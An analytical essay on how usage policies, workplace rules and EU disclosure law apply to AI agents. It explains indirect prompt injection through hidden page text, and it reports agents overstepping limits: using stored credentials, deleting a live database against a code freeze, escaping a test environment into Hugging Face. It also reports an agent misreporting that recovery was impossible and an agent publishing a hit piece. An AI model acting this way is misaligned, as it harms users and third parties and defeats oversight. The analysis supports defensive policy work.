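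Where the law permits, some high-risk decisions, such as paying an insurance claim, need no prior review because they wholly favour the individual. That is reasonable for the claimant, but it does not protect an insurer whose agent pays five hundred fraudulent claims overnight.

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents most of its changes as clarifications, prompted partly by Claude's "longer, more independent work". The main addition it describes is a set of controls on autonomous physical actions, which apply when hardware acts on Claude's output without human approval and could injure someone, for example by driving a vehicle or adjusting a drug dose. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time, and the equipment must go into a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic. The equipment, or a controller that does not depend on the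 model, must also enforce any limits needed for safety, such as a maximum speed or dose. These limits still work if the model is wrong and the supervisor has looked away, a protection that prior review cannot guarantee.

Google has changed its published policy least. It dates from December 2024 and deals mostly with "generating or distributing content". One entry bars automated decisions made without human supervision that materially harm individual rights in areas such as employment and healthcare. The entry is in a list of forbidden kinds of content, so read literally it prohibits content that "makes automated decisions". The meaning is clear enough, and a general ban on illegal activity covers many other harmful acts. But the policy gives little guidance on what an agent may do with a password or a payment card.

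### Oversight becomes the user's job

Anthropic's policy now makes users responsible for ensuring that agents they "build or deploy" comply with it, including in what the agents do "through tools, browsers, or connected systems". Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, concludes that a customer can no longer escape blame by claiming that the agent acted on its own. But the clause does not divide responsibility between builder and deployer. If one company builds a recruitment agent and an employer deploys it, Anthropic can hold either or both responsible.

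OpenAI has gone further in its *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, which include a section making the user responsible for the actions that "dots" and similar features take and the content these features share on the user's behalf. Dots are always-on agents that each have their own computer and work across the apps their user connects, as OpenAI described in September in *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026).

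OpenAI's terms also require the user to provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which means giving clear instructions, setting limits, and reviewing actions and communications. For purchases, the user must have permission to use the payment method, give the agent suitable guidance, watch the account, and quickly report errors to the bank or payment provider. Payment law may still protect a user whose agent buys the wrong thing, but the terms make the user, not OpenAI, responsible for the transaction.

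The difference between the two companies' clauses could matter in a dispute. Anthropic requires the user to *ensure* that the agent complies, so the user breaks the policy if the agent does not. OpenAI makes the user "responsible for" the agent's actions, which might mean only that the user bears the consequences, without having broken the policy. A user who also fails to supervise the agent properly, however, breaches OpenAI's separate duty of oversight.

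### A user orders fake reviews

Suppose the owner of the garden centre tells an agent to open fifty accounts under invented names and post a glowing review from each. All three developers prohibit this. Anthropic explicitly bans fake accounts and fake reviews, and its guidance for agents, *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, also prohibits artificial engagement on social media. The owner knew what would happen and wanted it, so the breach is the owner's.

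Anthropic reports that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms have used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Such cases were common enough that Anthropic gathered its scattered rules against these campaigns into one section of its 2026 policy.

Closing the account is a suitable response. The owner loses a tool that could post fifty reviews as easily as one, and Anthropic also prohibits using another account to get round a ban. The reviews the agent has already posted stay up until the review site removes them, and the owner can try another developer's agent. Still, a usage policy works about as well in this case as it would against someone who used a chatbot to write the reviews.

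### The agent uses a flatmate's password

In another household, the broadband contract is in a flatmate's name, and the flatmate's password is saved in the browser of a shared laptop. The householder asks an agent for a cheaper deal. The agent finds one, logs in as the flatmate and gives notice on the old contract. The householder learns of this from the confirmation, but the flatmate doesn't find out until the connection stops.

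Anthropic's guidance for agents covers the act almost exactly. Users may not use agents to "access or modify another person's account using their stored credentials without authorization". In ordinary English, though, someone who scratches a table while opening a parcel with a knife has not used the knife to scratch the table. On that reading of "use", the householder has not broken this rule. But the householder has still broken Anthropic's policy under its clause about agents, by failing to ensure that the agent complied. Under OpenAI's rules, the householder is responsible for the act, and whether they also breached the rules depends on whether they oversaw the agent adequately for a task as ordinary as changing broadband provider.

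Closing the householder's account does little good. The flatmate's contract remains cancelled, and the same model may take the same shortcut in the next household with a shared laptop. The developer could do more by changing the model, or by making it ask before it uses somebody else's password. The householder deserves some blame, because they could have kept the agent away from saved passwords, and would deserve much more if the agent had done this before and they had let it continue.

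In the Hugging Face break-in, the agents also used forbidden means to pursue a goal they had been assigned. But OpenAI both developed and ran those agents, so there was no customer whose account it could close.

### Hidden instructions on a web page

An agent that compares prices has to read web pages written by strangers. Its language model receives both the user's request and the contents of each page as text, and it can mistake text on a page for an instruction. An attacker can exploit this by adding white text on a white background, which the agent will read but a person won't see. The text might instruct any AI system visiting the page to send a link to everyone in the user's address book. If the model follows the instruction, the agent sends the messages from the user's real email account. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection. *Keep untrusted content from authorizing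 agent actions*, a guide by the pseudonymous author alokrm (2026), points out that the text can also arrive in documents, emails or the results of other software tools.

Anthropic and Google, in their policies or enforcement guidance, treat prompt injection mostly as something users do. Anthropic bars users from using it without permission to make the model produce harmful outputs, and Google lists it among attempts to get round safety protections. Those rules suit a person who types a trick into a chatbot, but whoever wrote the hidden text may never have opened an account with either company. The householder's agent fetched the text, and the writer has agreed to nothing, although one could argue that the writer "submits inputs" to Claude because the text ends up in the model.

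The householder's agent has sent what is probably spam or phishing. Anthropic forbids both, and the householder was supposed to ensure that the agent sent neither. On a literal reading, the householder has therefore breached the policy, despite being the attacker's first victim.

A short suspension of the account can still be right, because it stops the messages. OpenAI's consumer terms let the company suspend access if someone's use "could cause risk or harm" to others, which doesn't require a finding of fault. But a permanent ban would leave the web page up, where other agents could still read it.

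The guide puts the main defence in the software around the model. If a user asks an assistant to summarise a customer's message, and the message contains an instruction to send an email, that instruction does not give the assistant permission to send one. The application should check each proposed action and block any that the user did not authorise. The agent's developer can build in this check, but the householder can do little beyond choosing which apps and accounts to connect.

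### A deleted stock database

In the last case, the garden centre's computer is running out of space, and the owner asks an agent to tidy it up. The agent deletes a large folder that nobody has opened for a month. The folder contained the only copy of the stock and supplier records, and the spring orders are due on Friday. The case involves no deceit and no stranger's account.

The deletion does not clearly breach either usage policy. Anthropic's high-risk recommendations concern individuals, and the policy expressly excludes business operations that do not advise or decide about a specific person. Its rules on physical actions cover hardware that can hurt someone, and its rules on computer systems cover unauthorised access, but the owner gave the agent access. OpenAI forbids the destruction of "another's system or property", and these records belonged to the owner. The owner comes closer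 to breaching OpenAI's service terms, having arguably failed to set limits or review the deletion. Even then, closing the account would only penalise the person who lost the database.

A developer could reply that a usage policy exists to protect other people from the user, and that businesses may take risks with their own files. That is a fair answer for a garden centre, but a weaker one if suppliers go unpaid or customers lose their orders. It also doesn't explain why Anthropic has stricter rules for machinery. If the same agent ran a powerful boiler in the greenhouse, Anthropic would require safe operating limits that the model could not override, because a fault might injure someone. Anthropic's policy does not require similar limits for files, such as having the agent move files to a folder it cannot empty or keeping a backup it cannot access, though either would be easy enough to build.

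### Why developers put the responsibility on users

Developers have good reasons for holding users responsible. The user sets the goal and decides which accounts, apps and payment methods the agent can reach. The user also knows things the developer does not, such as whether a company has agreed to a security test or whether the flatmate said yes. If "the agent did it" were a complete excuse, spammers would use it. OpenAI also argues that it gives users the means to control its agents. Its account of dots describes custom rules users can set and a separate check before dots act.

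The argument is strongest for what the user controls. Someone who connects a bank account to an agent and sets no spending limit has made a choice and can fairly be held responsible for it. The argument is weaker for the agent's individual steps, which, as the British regulators warned, may happen too fast for the user to follow. OpenAI expects users to review actions and communications, but people use an always-on agent partly so that they can do something else. OpenAI's terms also warn customers, in capital letters, not to enable a third-party app unless they have reviewed the app's terms and privacy policy, so someone with a dozen connected apps would have a dozen sets of documents to review.

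Developers are also better placed to learn from mistakes. A householder sees one strange cancellation, whereas the developer may see the same one in a thousand households and can change the model for all of them. OpenAI's separate check before dots act is a measure of this kind, and Anthropic's independent limits for machinery are similar because they do not rely on a person catching every error. Users still need to take care, but when an agent uses a forbidden means that its user neither asked for nor could have expected, acting against the user's account is a poor remedy.

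The policies also make it harder for users to find out what their agents might do. An employer could test whether the recruitment agent obeys hidden instructions in a CV by planting some in a fake application. But OpenAI prohibits "unsolicited safety testing" without defining it, and Anthropic requires prior authorisation for prompt injection that gets the model to produce harmful outputs. A harmless test might be allowed, but a cautious employer would have to ask the developer first.

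## Workplace AI policies: from checking text to limiting access

An employer controls the accounts, files and payment cards that an agent uses at work, so it can prevent accidents that an AI developer can mostly only penalise afterwards. Workplace AI policies written for chatbots make little use of this control. They typically require staff to use only approved tools, keep confidential data out of prompts, check output before using it, and accept responsibility for the result.

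### Four rules written for chatbots

Suppose a recruiter has an agent with access to work email, shared files and the applicant database. The recruiter can be bound by all four rules and still have little control over what the agent does.

The damage an AI agent can do depends on what the employer connects it to, so a list of approved tools is a poor guide to risk. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes how GovTech, the government's technology agency, introduced two coding agents for its staff in October 2025 and a third in April 2026. To limit the damage they could do, GovTech also restricted what the agents could connect to. In the first phase, staff could use them only on lower-risk systems and could not link them to other tools through MCP, a common standard for such links.

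The rule on confidential data assumes that a person types or pastes the data in. A recruiter who pastes a candidate's medical note into a chatbot knows they are sharing it. An agent searching the inbox for the candidate's start date may open the same note, and the recruiter cannot prevent this without knowing in advance which emails the agent will read. The agent also chooses what to pass on. Google and several Singaporean agencies tested an agent on applications for social assistance, and in a significant number of cases it included personal details that the application did not need. Its logged reasoning showed that it sometimes assumed it had to include everything it had been given.

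PwC Singapore's guidance sensibly treats the sections of internal reports that its agents write as first drafts, which people must check for accuracy and completeness before relying on them. That works for drafts, but *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes active files because they match the word "old". If an agent did this to the recruiter's files, there would be no draft for anyone to check before the files were deleted.

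The last rule, that the employee remains responsible, is harder to apply fairly if someone in IT has given the agent access to the whole database. If the agent works through the recruiter's login, the system's records will also list the recruiter as the person who deleted the files. Disciplining the recruiter won't restore the files or stop IT from giving the next agent the same access.

### How Replit's agent deleted a live database

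Replit sells a service that builds software from instructions in plain English. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin was using Replit's agent to build an app for members of SaaStr, a community he founded for software entrepreneurs.

On about the ninth day, the agent ran commands that deleted the app's live database, even though Lemkin had a code freeze in place, which meant the agent was not supposed to change anything. According to SaaStr, the database held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, and the agent had ignored eleven warnings in capital letters about making changes. The agent deleted the database after some queries returned nothing. It later attributed its actions to panic, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause.

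Replit also used the same database for previews, testing and the live app, which Lemkin had not realised. An agent that was supposedly still developing the app could therefore destroy real records.

The agent then falsely reported that it had destroyed every version of the database and that recovery was impossible. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025) quotes Lemkin's post of 19 July saying that Replit's rollback had worked after all, but Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data manually. In both accounts the records were recovered, although heise online's *Artificial intelligence* puts the working time lost at about 100 hours. The Stack noted that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes. The agent apparently lacked that information. According to TechTarget, Replit's chief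 executive, Amjad Masad, said that it "didn't have access to the proper internal docs".

Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV. Replit also began giving each app separate development and live databases and restricting the agent to the development one by default. It announced a planning mode in which users could discuss changes without the agent making any.

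A list of approved tools would not have prevented the deletion, since an employer might well have approved Replit, which advertised itself as "the safest place for vibe coding". Making Lemkin responsible would not have helped either, because he ran the company and was already watching the agent closely. The usual rule on confidential data would not have applied, because it covers leaks and nothing leaked. A stricter rule that kept real records out of unfinished apps would have helped a great deal, because the agent would have deleted only test data.

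The rule on checking output could not have stopped the deletion either, but it would have been useful an hour later, when the agent claimed that recovery was impossible. The rule was written for text like this, which a person can read and judge. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he knew now, he would have challenged what the agent told him.

### Rules, instructions and limits

A workplace policy is written for staff, who can read it and be fired for ignoring it. Lemkin's code freeze was an instruction to the agent and worked only while the model followed it. With separate databases, the system enforces the limit. If the agent's account has no permission to delete live records, a command to delete them fails, however the model interprets its instructions.

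IMDA advises organisations to prefer limits of this last kind, especially for riskier actions, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in a prompt. Prompts also vary between employees, whereas an employer can set the same limit for everyone.

Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses such limits for an agent that runs its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential specifying which employee records the agent may use, which expense claims are eligible, and the maximum total of the bank transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The hardware also withholds salaries and bank details from the agent and gives it only reference codes, so an attacker who tricked the agent could not get it to reveal an account number. The maximum won't prevent every mistake, because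 it includes a margin above basic salaries, and a small overpayment could fit within that margin.

Spending limits are useful even when an agent does what its user wants. Three and a half days into the project, Lemkin had run up $607.70 in charges on top of a $25 monthly plan. Lemkin was happy to pay, but an employer with fifty staff spending like this might prefer software that stops the agent at an agreed sum.

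Access limits can also fail, as when OpenAI's models got out of a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face. They cover only what somebody thought to restrict. Replit's separate databases protect an app's records but not its code, and SaaStr doubted that even the planning mode would enforce a code freeze. Some risks are also hard to control through permissions. An email system can stop the recruiter's agent from writing to anyone outside the company, but it cannot distinguish a tactful rejection from a cruel one, so somebody still has to read the draft.

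Employers can make that reading more useful by choosing what kind of change the agent may make. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, distinguish changes that are easy to undo, such as drafts and pending records, from those that are hard to undo, such as final submissions and payments. They stress that whether an action can be undone depends on the action, not on who approved it. If the recruiter's agent can only mark applicants as "pending rejection", a wrong ranking can still be corrected in the database until a person sends the emails. Having a manager approve emails that the agent then sends itself gives less protection, because no one can unsend them.

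### What Singapore's framework asks of employers

Singapore launched its framework in January 2026, and IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. It keeps part of each of the four old rules but moves much of the work from the user to the organisation.

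Under the framework, each agent should have its own verifiable identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent, even when the product has been approved. A central register should list every agent and its permissions, and records should distinguish what an agent did independently from what it did for a particular user. If the recruiter's agent has a separate account, the employer can see whether the agent or the recruiter deleted the files, and can shut the agent out without locking the recruiter out of their email.

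For confidential data, IMDA recommends "least privilege", meaning the minimum access to tools and data that the task requires. Access should normally expire after a set time or session, and should not exceed what the person authorising it is allowed to see. The recruiter's agent could then open the applications for one vacancy but not the medical notes in another folder.

These access limits need testing. City Developments Limited, a Singaporean property company, had the consultancy Knovel Engineering test an internal system that answered staff questions about the business. Knovel logged in through accounts with restricted access and asked indirect questions, such as a property employee's question about a hotel's fourth-quarter revenue. It then compared the answers with those given to authorised users to check for leaks. A rule about what staff may type into prompts would not have covered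 this risk, because a question about a hotel contains no confidential data.

IMDA wants humans to approve high-stakes or irreversible actions beforehand, rather than relying on a check of the finished output. Its examples include permanently deleting data, making payments and sending communications. Read literally, the last example covers every email the recruiter's agent sends, though IMDA also accepts that people cannot continuously oversee every agent at scale. If the approver cannot be reached, the system should refuse the action by default.

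Dayos, a Singaporean software company, shows how an employer might choose which actions need approval. It scored its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether human review was realistic. Its agent now resolves about 60% of requests without an engineer, including password resets and access requests, and a reviewer audits a sample later. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent does not touch the remaining 10%, such as security changes. Dayos treats the first group as fully reversible, which is questionable for access requests because someone given access by mistake may read files before the company withdraws it.

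The framework still makes employees responsible for how they use agents, but it also gives duties to others. Leaders decide what agents may be used for and which data they may reach, product teams test and monitor them, and security teams set basic protections. Employers should train users, tell them what an agent can do, and give them someone to contact when it malfunctions. PwC Singapore's report-drafting system has a named owner who is responsible for its appropriate use, while the team that built it handles changes to the model. The framework also calls for failure logs that nobody can delete and a way to take a malfunctioning agent offline. Under the old policy, a recruiter could be responsible for an agent without any of these measures in place.

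Small employers will find this difficult. A garden centre has no security team and can enforce only the limits its software provides. IMDA suggests asking suppliers for features such as separate agent identities and logs, and giving the agent less to do if those features are missing. Larger employers face technical gaps too. IMDA concedes that current identity systems work poorly when one agent acts for several people with different permissions or creates further agents.

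Narrow access also makes agents less useful. Stability Solutions, a data infrastructure company, runs 26 internal agents and gives them as much information as possible. When its engineers plan an upgrade, the system can warn them about a marketing campaign that the upgrade might disrupt. An agent confined to engineering files would miss the conflict. The company is stricter with an agent that talks to outsiders and gives it only selected data. Letting internal agents read widely but change very little may be a reasonable trade-off, provided the employer accepts how much a single compromised agent could leak.

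### Rewriting "check the output"

The old rule might be one sentence: "Check AI-generated content before you use it." A version that also covers actions has to be longer:

> Staff must check AI-generated content before relying on it. Each agent must have its own account, a named owner and only the access its task needs. The agent must not permanently delete records, send messages outside the company or exceed its spending limit unless a person has seen the information behind that specific action and approved it. IT must enforce these limits in software, log the agent's actions, keep backups that the agent cannot reach, and be able to close its account immediately. A product must not connect to live systems unless it can enforce all of these limits.

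Under this clause, the recruiter's agent could still rank several hundred applicants and draft their rejections, but it could not send them until the recruiter had seen the ranking and approved each rejection. An employer that wanted to save the time spent on review would have to decide openly to let the agent reject people without it. The clause's last sentence would have kept Replit's 2025 agent away from Lemkin's real records until the company had separated its databases.

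## Telling people that they are dealing with an agent

The limits an employer places on an agent protect the employer's files and money. An applicant won't learn from them who wrote an email, and an employee in a phone shop won't learn that the customer in the chat window is software. Disclosure duties, which are among the oldest rules on conversational software, are supposed to provide that information. Their drafters mostly had in mind a member of the public who opens a chat on a company's website. When a customer uses an agent, the company's own staff may need the notice.

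### What a notice is for

In the EU the main rule is Article 50(1) of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's transparency guidelines of 20 July, the rule is meant to reduce impersonation, fraud and manipulation, and to let people "calibrate their trust", which means relying on a system only as much as it deserves.

For a chatbot's user, calibrating trust mostly means checking the advice before following it. The shop employee, who is taking an order from the broadband agent rather than advice, needs to know whether the customer really wants this contract, whether the agent is authorised to accept the terms, and whom to call if the order is a mistake. The employee won't learn any of this from being told that the customer's messages come from a machine, but will have a reason to ask.

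### What Article 50(1) requires

The provider must design the system so that people learn they are interacting with AI, no matter who later uses it. The company that markets the broadband agent therefore has to build in the notice. The householder has no duty under this paragraph, and neither does a garden centre that only subscribes to an agent. But a garden centre that has an agent built and runs it under its own name becomes the provider.

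The duty to notify people applies only if the product is an AI system, its provider intends it to interact, the interaction is direct, and the other party is a human being. The Commission reads "interaction" as a two-way exchange, in which a person can provide input and the system can respond with words or actions. Either side may start the exchange, and one message with one reply is enough. Spam filters and recommender systems don't qualify, so a comparison site that ranks broadband offers doesn't need this notice. An agent that reads the same ranking and then writes to the shop does need it.

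An interaction with AI is not "direct" if the AI's output reaches someone only through another person. When a customer service representative reads and sends replies drafted by AI, the customer is dealing with the representative. The Commission adds that the "mere possibility" of human review does not remove the duty.

The provider can leave out the notice if the AI is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", a standard that comes from consumer law. The Commission limits this exception to cases with "almost no doubt left", because people who know that agents exist may still not recognise one. A code-review chatbot available only to professional developers qualifies, but a helpdesk chatbot on an online platform does not. A second exception covers systems that the law authorises for fighting crime, such as undercover agents, but not public services where people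 report offences.

Article 50(5) requires the notice to be clear and distinguishable, and to be given no later than the first interaction. Interactive systems that were already on the market got no extra time to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain to the authorities.

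### What the guidelines add for agents

Article 50(1) doesn't mention agents, but the guidelines discuss them at length. *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published*, by the law firm William Fry, calls the result a "decisively agentic reading". Some of that reading follows closely from the Act, and some is new.

The Act covers systems that providers *intend* to interact with people, but the Commission's guidelines cover any agent *capable* of doing so, whether with the person instructing it or with somebody else. Without this broader reading, a provider could argue that it built its agent to use websites and never intended it to contact people. DLA Piper (2026) keeps the word "intended" in its summary of the guidelines, and a court might prefer that wording too.

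A provider often can't know in advance who its agent will interact with. The Commission says that in such cases the provider should build disclosure into the agent's architecture and instruct the agent to identify itself wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely. This goes slightly beyond the Act, whose wording already concerns design.

The Commission's boldest addition is that an agent "must" disclose the person it is acting for. It gives two good reasons, the delegation of authority and the need for accountability. But Article 50(1) requires only that people learn they are interacting with an AI system. If an authority fined a provider solely because its agent did not name the householder it was acting for, the authority would have trouble identifying the provision that the provider had broken.

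The guidelines also call for an agent to identify itself to its own user at every new interaction and at key steps, such as when the user authorises something or receives a report. The Act itself only requires disclosure no later than the first interaction.

### Five encounters

In all of the following cases, any duty under Article 50(1) falls on the provider. The cases differ widely in whom the provider must inform and whether the agent can sensibly name its principal.

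If an agent opens the live chat on a broadband company's website and an employee answers, the agent must identify itself in its first message. This applies even though the employee speaks for a company, because the Commission expressly includes people who represent one. The employee might guess from the speed of the replies that they come from an agent, but a guess leaves some doubt, so the notice is still needed. If a supervisor takes over the chat, the agent must tell the supervisor too, because the duty applies to each new person.

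The provider cannot know the principal's name when it designs the agent, but it can have the agent take the name from the user's account. This usually works, but if the existing contract is in the flatmate's name, the employee still won't know whether the flatmate has agreed, even if the agent correctly reports that it acts for the householder.

The new line needs a hole in the wall of the householder's rented home, so the agent emails the landlord for permission. The Commission gives nearly the same example, an agent's email with an AI label at the top. The landlord should see the label on the first email, and that one notice will probably be enough for the rest of the exchange. The label is more important if the agent writes from the householder's own address, because the landlord will see the householder's name and have good reason to think that the householder wrote the message.

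The guidelines make the exemption depend on whether a person has "properly reviewed" the text, so clicking "approve" does not always remove the need for notice. A householder who reads the draft, corrects it and sends it is the landlord's real correspondent, and no notice is necessary. One who approves six messages without opening them has had little more than the chance to review them.

Suppose the agent cancels the old contract through an online form, and a clerk processes it the next morning. Article 50(1) probably doesn't apply at this stage, because the clerk sees what the agent wrote but cannot answer through the form, and the exchange is far from real time. If the clerk emails a question and the agent replies, they are interacting, and the reply must contain the notice.

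A cautious provider would put the notice on the form, since a follow-up question is fairly likely. But a form with only drop-down menus and a date box has nowhere to put it. An agent can identify itself to the website by technical means, such as a digital signature, without the clerk seeing it, and the Commission does not consider markings sufficient if people can't perceive them. The form names the principal, so the clerk knows who the customer is but not that an agent was involved.

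The broadband company may also use an agent to negotiate. Exchanges between machines fall outside Article 50(1) if their output is not meant to reach a person, so neither agent has to disclose anything to the other. But the householder's agent may not be able to tell whether it is dealing with a person or software, and companies often have an employee take over a conversation that software began. The simplest design is to give the same notice in every conversation. The agent has no duty to tell a machine whom it represents, though the company will want a name before it opens an account.

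The householder at the end of the chain is still a person. The Commission says an agent should identify itself to its user at key steps, including when it has relied on another AI system's output. But the guidelines don't clearly require the agent to tell the householder that the offer awaiting approval came from a machine.

Before signing, the agent posts on a public neighbourhood forum to ask whether the new company is reliable, and replies to the people who answer. The guidelines list bots on social networks among the systems they cover. People who join the thread late may never see a notice in the first post, so a label on the account or on every post works better.

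The provider may well have the name of the principal, here the householder, but publishing it beside a question about their home tells strangers more than they need to know, particularly on a forum where everyone else uses a pseudonym. The Commission makes no exception for such cases and doesn't specify whether "on behalf of a private user" would be enough.

Article 50(4) also requires a deployer to label AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. A householder's question about broadband is unlikely to qualify, and personal users are exempt anyway. But if the garden centre's agent posts advice on the safety of a weedkiller, the garden centre must label it. The label isn't required if someone with relevant knowledge has reviewed the substance of the text, not just its spelling, and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it.

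### Notices that people stop reading

One objection is that people ignore notices they see all day. If agents become common, the shop employee may see "I am an AI agent" eighty times in a shift and start to ignore it, as people do with cookie banners.

The Commission acknowledges this problem, which it calls "banner blindness", and responds that notices should be proportionate to the risk. It considers one prominent notice before the first interaction usually enough, and reserves reminders for riskier settings, such as financial advice, AI companions and systems that children use. The system must also disclose what it is whenever a person asks or seems likely to be confused. This last requirement is the best part of the reply, because people get the notice when they want to know.

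The reply is less convincing for the agent's own user. One of the Commission's reasons for reminders, in addition to the notices at key steps, is the need for "awareness and control over the actions of AI agents". A householder who set up the agent last week knows that it is an agent. Repeating this above every request for payment adds nothing and may teach the householder to click past the amount too. A provider might claim an exception because the AI is obvious to such a user, but the Commission rules that out for products that vulnerable people may use, which would include most household agents.

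For the shop employee, the objection is a reason to improve the notice rather than drop it. Unlike the words "AI agent", which will be the same in every chat, the principal's name changes each time and is relevant to the employee's decision. This is a practical argument for the Commission's boldest addition, even though that addition has a weak basis in the Act.

The name is useful only if it is true, and a thief's agent could claim to act for the flatmate. The Commission suggests that agents disclose their identity verifiably, as far as feasible. It mentions the EU's digital identity wallets, which could hold proof of what an agent is and what it may do. Until shops can check such proof, the employee has to rely on what the agent claims.

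### Two American laws

California's bot law, *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, puts the duty on "any person" who uses a bot, which includes companies and government agencies as well as individuals, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The householder could therefore be liable for using the agent, whereas the EU rule puts no duty on the householder.

In practice the householder faces little legal risk, because the law requires an intent to deceive for the sake of a sale or a vote. A householder who typed "find me a cheaper broadband contract" without thinking about how the agent would introduce itself had no such intent. The shop employee may have been wrong about who was typing, but that doesn't prove the householder meant to deceive anyone. Permission for a hole in the wall also isn't obviously a sale.

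The definition of a bot is also a problem because it excludes some accounts that agents use. Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019) gives the example of a spam Twitter account, which fits the definition well because a machine produces all or substantially all of the posts. But if the broadband agent sends three messages from an email account that the householder uses every day, the account isn't a bot. An agent using a real person's account is more likely to fool the landlord than one using a new account with a strange name, yet only the new account meets the definition.

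The failed bill to amend the law would have removed much of this difficulty. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410* (2025), the bill would have required bots to disclose their identity before interacting with anyone, answer truthfully when asked about it, and refrain from posing as human. The householder's state of mind would then matter much less.

Maine enacted a law in 2025 that does not require intent to mislead. It forbids using a chatbot or other computer technology in trade with consumers in a way that may lead a reasonable consumer to believe they are dealing with a human, unless the consumer gets a clear and conspicuous notice. The law treats whoever deploys the chatbot in trade as its user, and it protects the customer. It would apply to a broadband company whose AI sales agent chats with householders.

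If the roles are reversed and the householder's agent chats with the company's employee, Maine's law gives the employee no right to a notice, because the employee is not a consumer. The EU rule protects both the householder and the employee, because it covers any human being the system interacts with, regardless of intent.

### What developers had documented

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues examined public information on 30 prominent agents. Among other things, they checked whether each agent identifies itself as AI to "non-user humans", such as the shop employee and the landlord. They found no documented default disclosure to users or third parties for 21 of the 30.

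Business platforms generally left it to their customers to tell people about the AI. In the EU, a provider may let the customer choose the wording, but the provider must still ensure that people who deal with the agent learn that it is an AI. This duty may instead fall on a customer that builds a new system on the platform and puts it into service under its own name, because that customer may itself be a provider.

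The figure of 21 is based on what developers wrote down, because Staufer and colleagues did not test any agent. Some of the 21 may identify themselves as agents in practice, and some agents documented as doing so may not. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the entry on identification cites the company's position on watermarking and its ban on using Claude to impersonate a human. That ban is addressed to customers and doesn't show that the agent identifies itself to anyone.

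The findings also predate the EU duty. AI Agent Index's *Further Details* describes the Index as a snapshot of 31 December 2025, seven months before Article 50 applied. Only 23% of the companies responded to a request for corrections, and substantive comments covered four agents. The Index is good evidence that disclosure to outsiders was not a standard, advertised feature when developers could decide for themselves, but it cannot show how many developers comply now.

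### An agent attacks a volunteer

In February 2026 an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to matplotlib, a Python charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software for running agents on users' own computers. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer matplotlib maintainer, rejected the change because the project requires a human who understands the code. The agent then researched Shambaugh and published a post accusing the maintainer of prejudice, insecurity and protecting a "little fiefdom". The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) contains Shambaugh's account, with extracts from the post.

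Shambaugh knew that the agent was not a person. Its website introduced it as "a scientific coding specialist", but Willison (2026) thought the proposed code was clearly AI-generated and noticed a suspicious string of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji in the profile, a running joke among OpenClaw users. Shambaugh explains in a follow-up, The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, that knowing this helped because a 1,100-word rant from an AI was at least not the work of an obsessive human who might turn violent.

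Shambaugh couldn't find out whose agent it was, so there was nobody to ask for a correction or tell to switch the agent off.

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator denied ordering the post or reading it before publication. The agent had instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down. The operator had also switched between models from different companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did, and left it running for six days after the attack. An anonymous denial is weak evidence, but Shambaugh believed it. The activity records described in The Shamblog are consistent with it, since the agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the post eight hours in.

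California's bot law would not have helped Shambaugh. The account was plainly a bot, but nobody was using it to sell anything or seek votes, and its post complained about the treatment of AI agents. Article 50(1) did not yet apply. If the same thing happened today with a sufficient link to the EU, the first difficulty would be identifying the provider. The Commission notes that Article 50 covers free and open-source systems but not suppliers of mere components. If OpenClaw is only a component, the provider may be the operator who put the agent together, whom Shambaugh could not trace.

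The Commission's requirement to name the principal covers the missing information, but an operator who wants to stay hidden can leave the name out or invent one. Shambaugh wants rules that make agents traceable to their owners and require platforms to enforce them. GitHub, where the agent submitted its code, could in principle require a verified owner for every agent-run account. It would first have to identify those accounts, which could mean asking human volunteers to prove that they are human.

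## Whose permission an agent needs to enter a website or account

A chatbot answers inside its developer's product, but an agent enters websites and accounts on other companies' computers. When the broadband agent logs in to the old provider's site to give notice, the householder who holds the account has allowed it, but the provider that owns the site may not have, because many sites' terms forbid automated tools or shared passwords. If the provider objects, the visit may be a crime, a breach of contract or neither, depending on the law.

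### Tool or visitor

If an agent is just a tool, like a browser or a password manager, the customer's permission is enough for it to enter their broadband account. Customers choose their own browsers, and hardly anyone would think to ask the broadband company first. But an agent can also be seen as a separate business that visits the site for the customer, and the company never agreed to deal with that business.

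The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of the western US, faced a similar dispute in 2016. Power Ventures ran a site that gathered a person's contacts from several social networks on one page. With its users' consent, it also sent promotional messages to their friends inside Facebook, and it continued after Facebook told it in writing to stop. As Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains, the court held that a platform may revoke a third party's access even if users have willingly shared their passwords, so a user's permission does not imply the platform's once the platform has refused.

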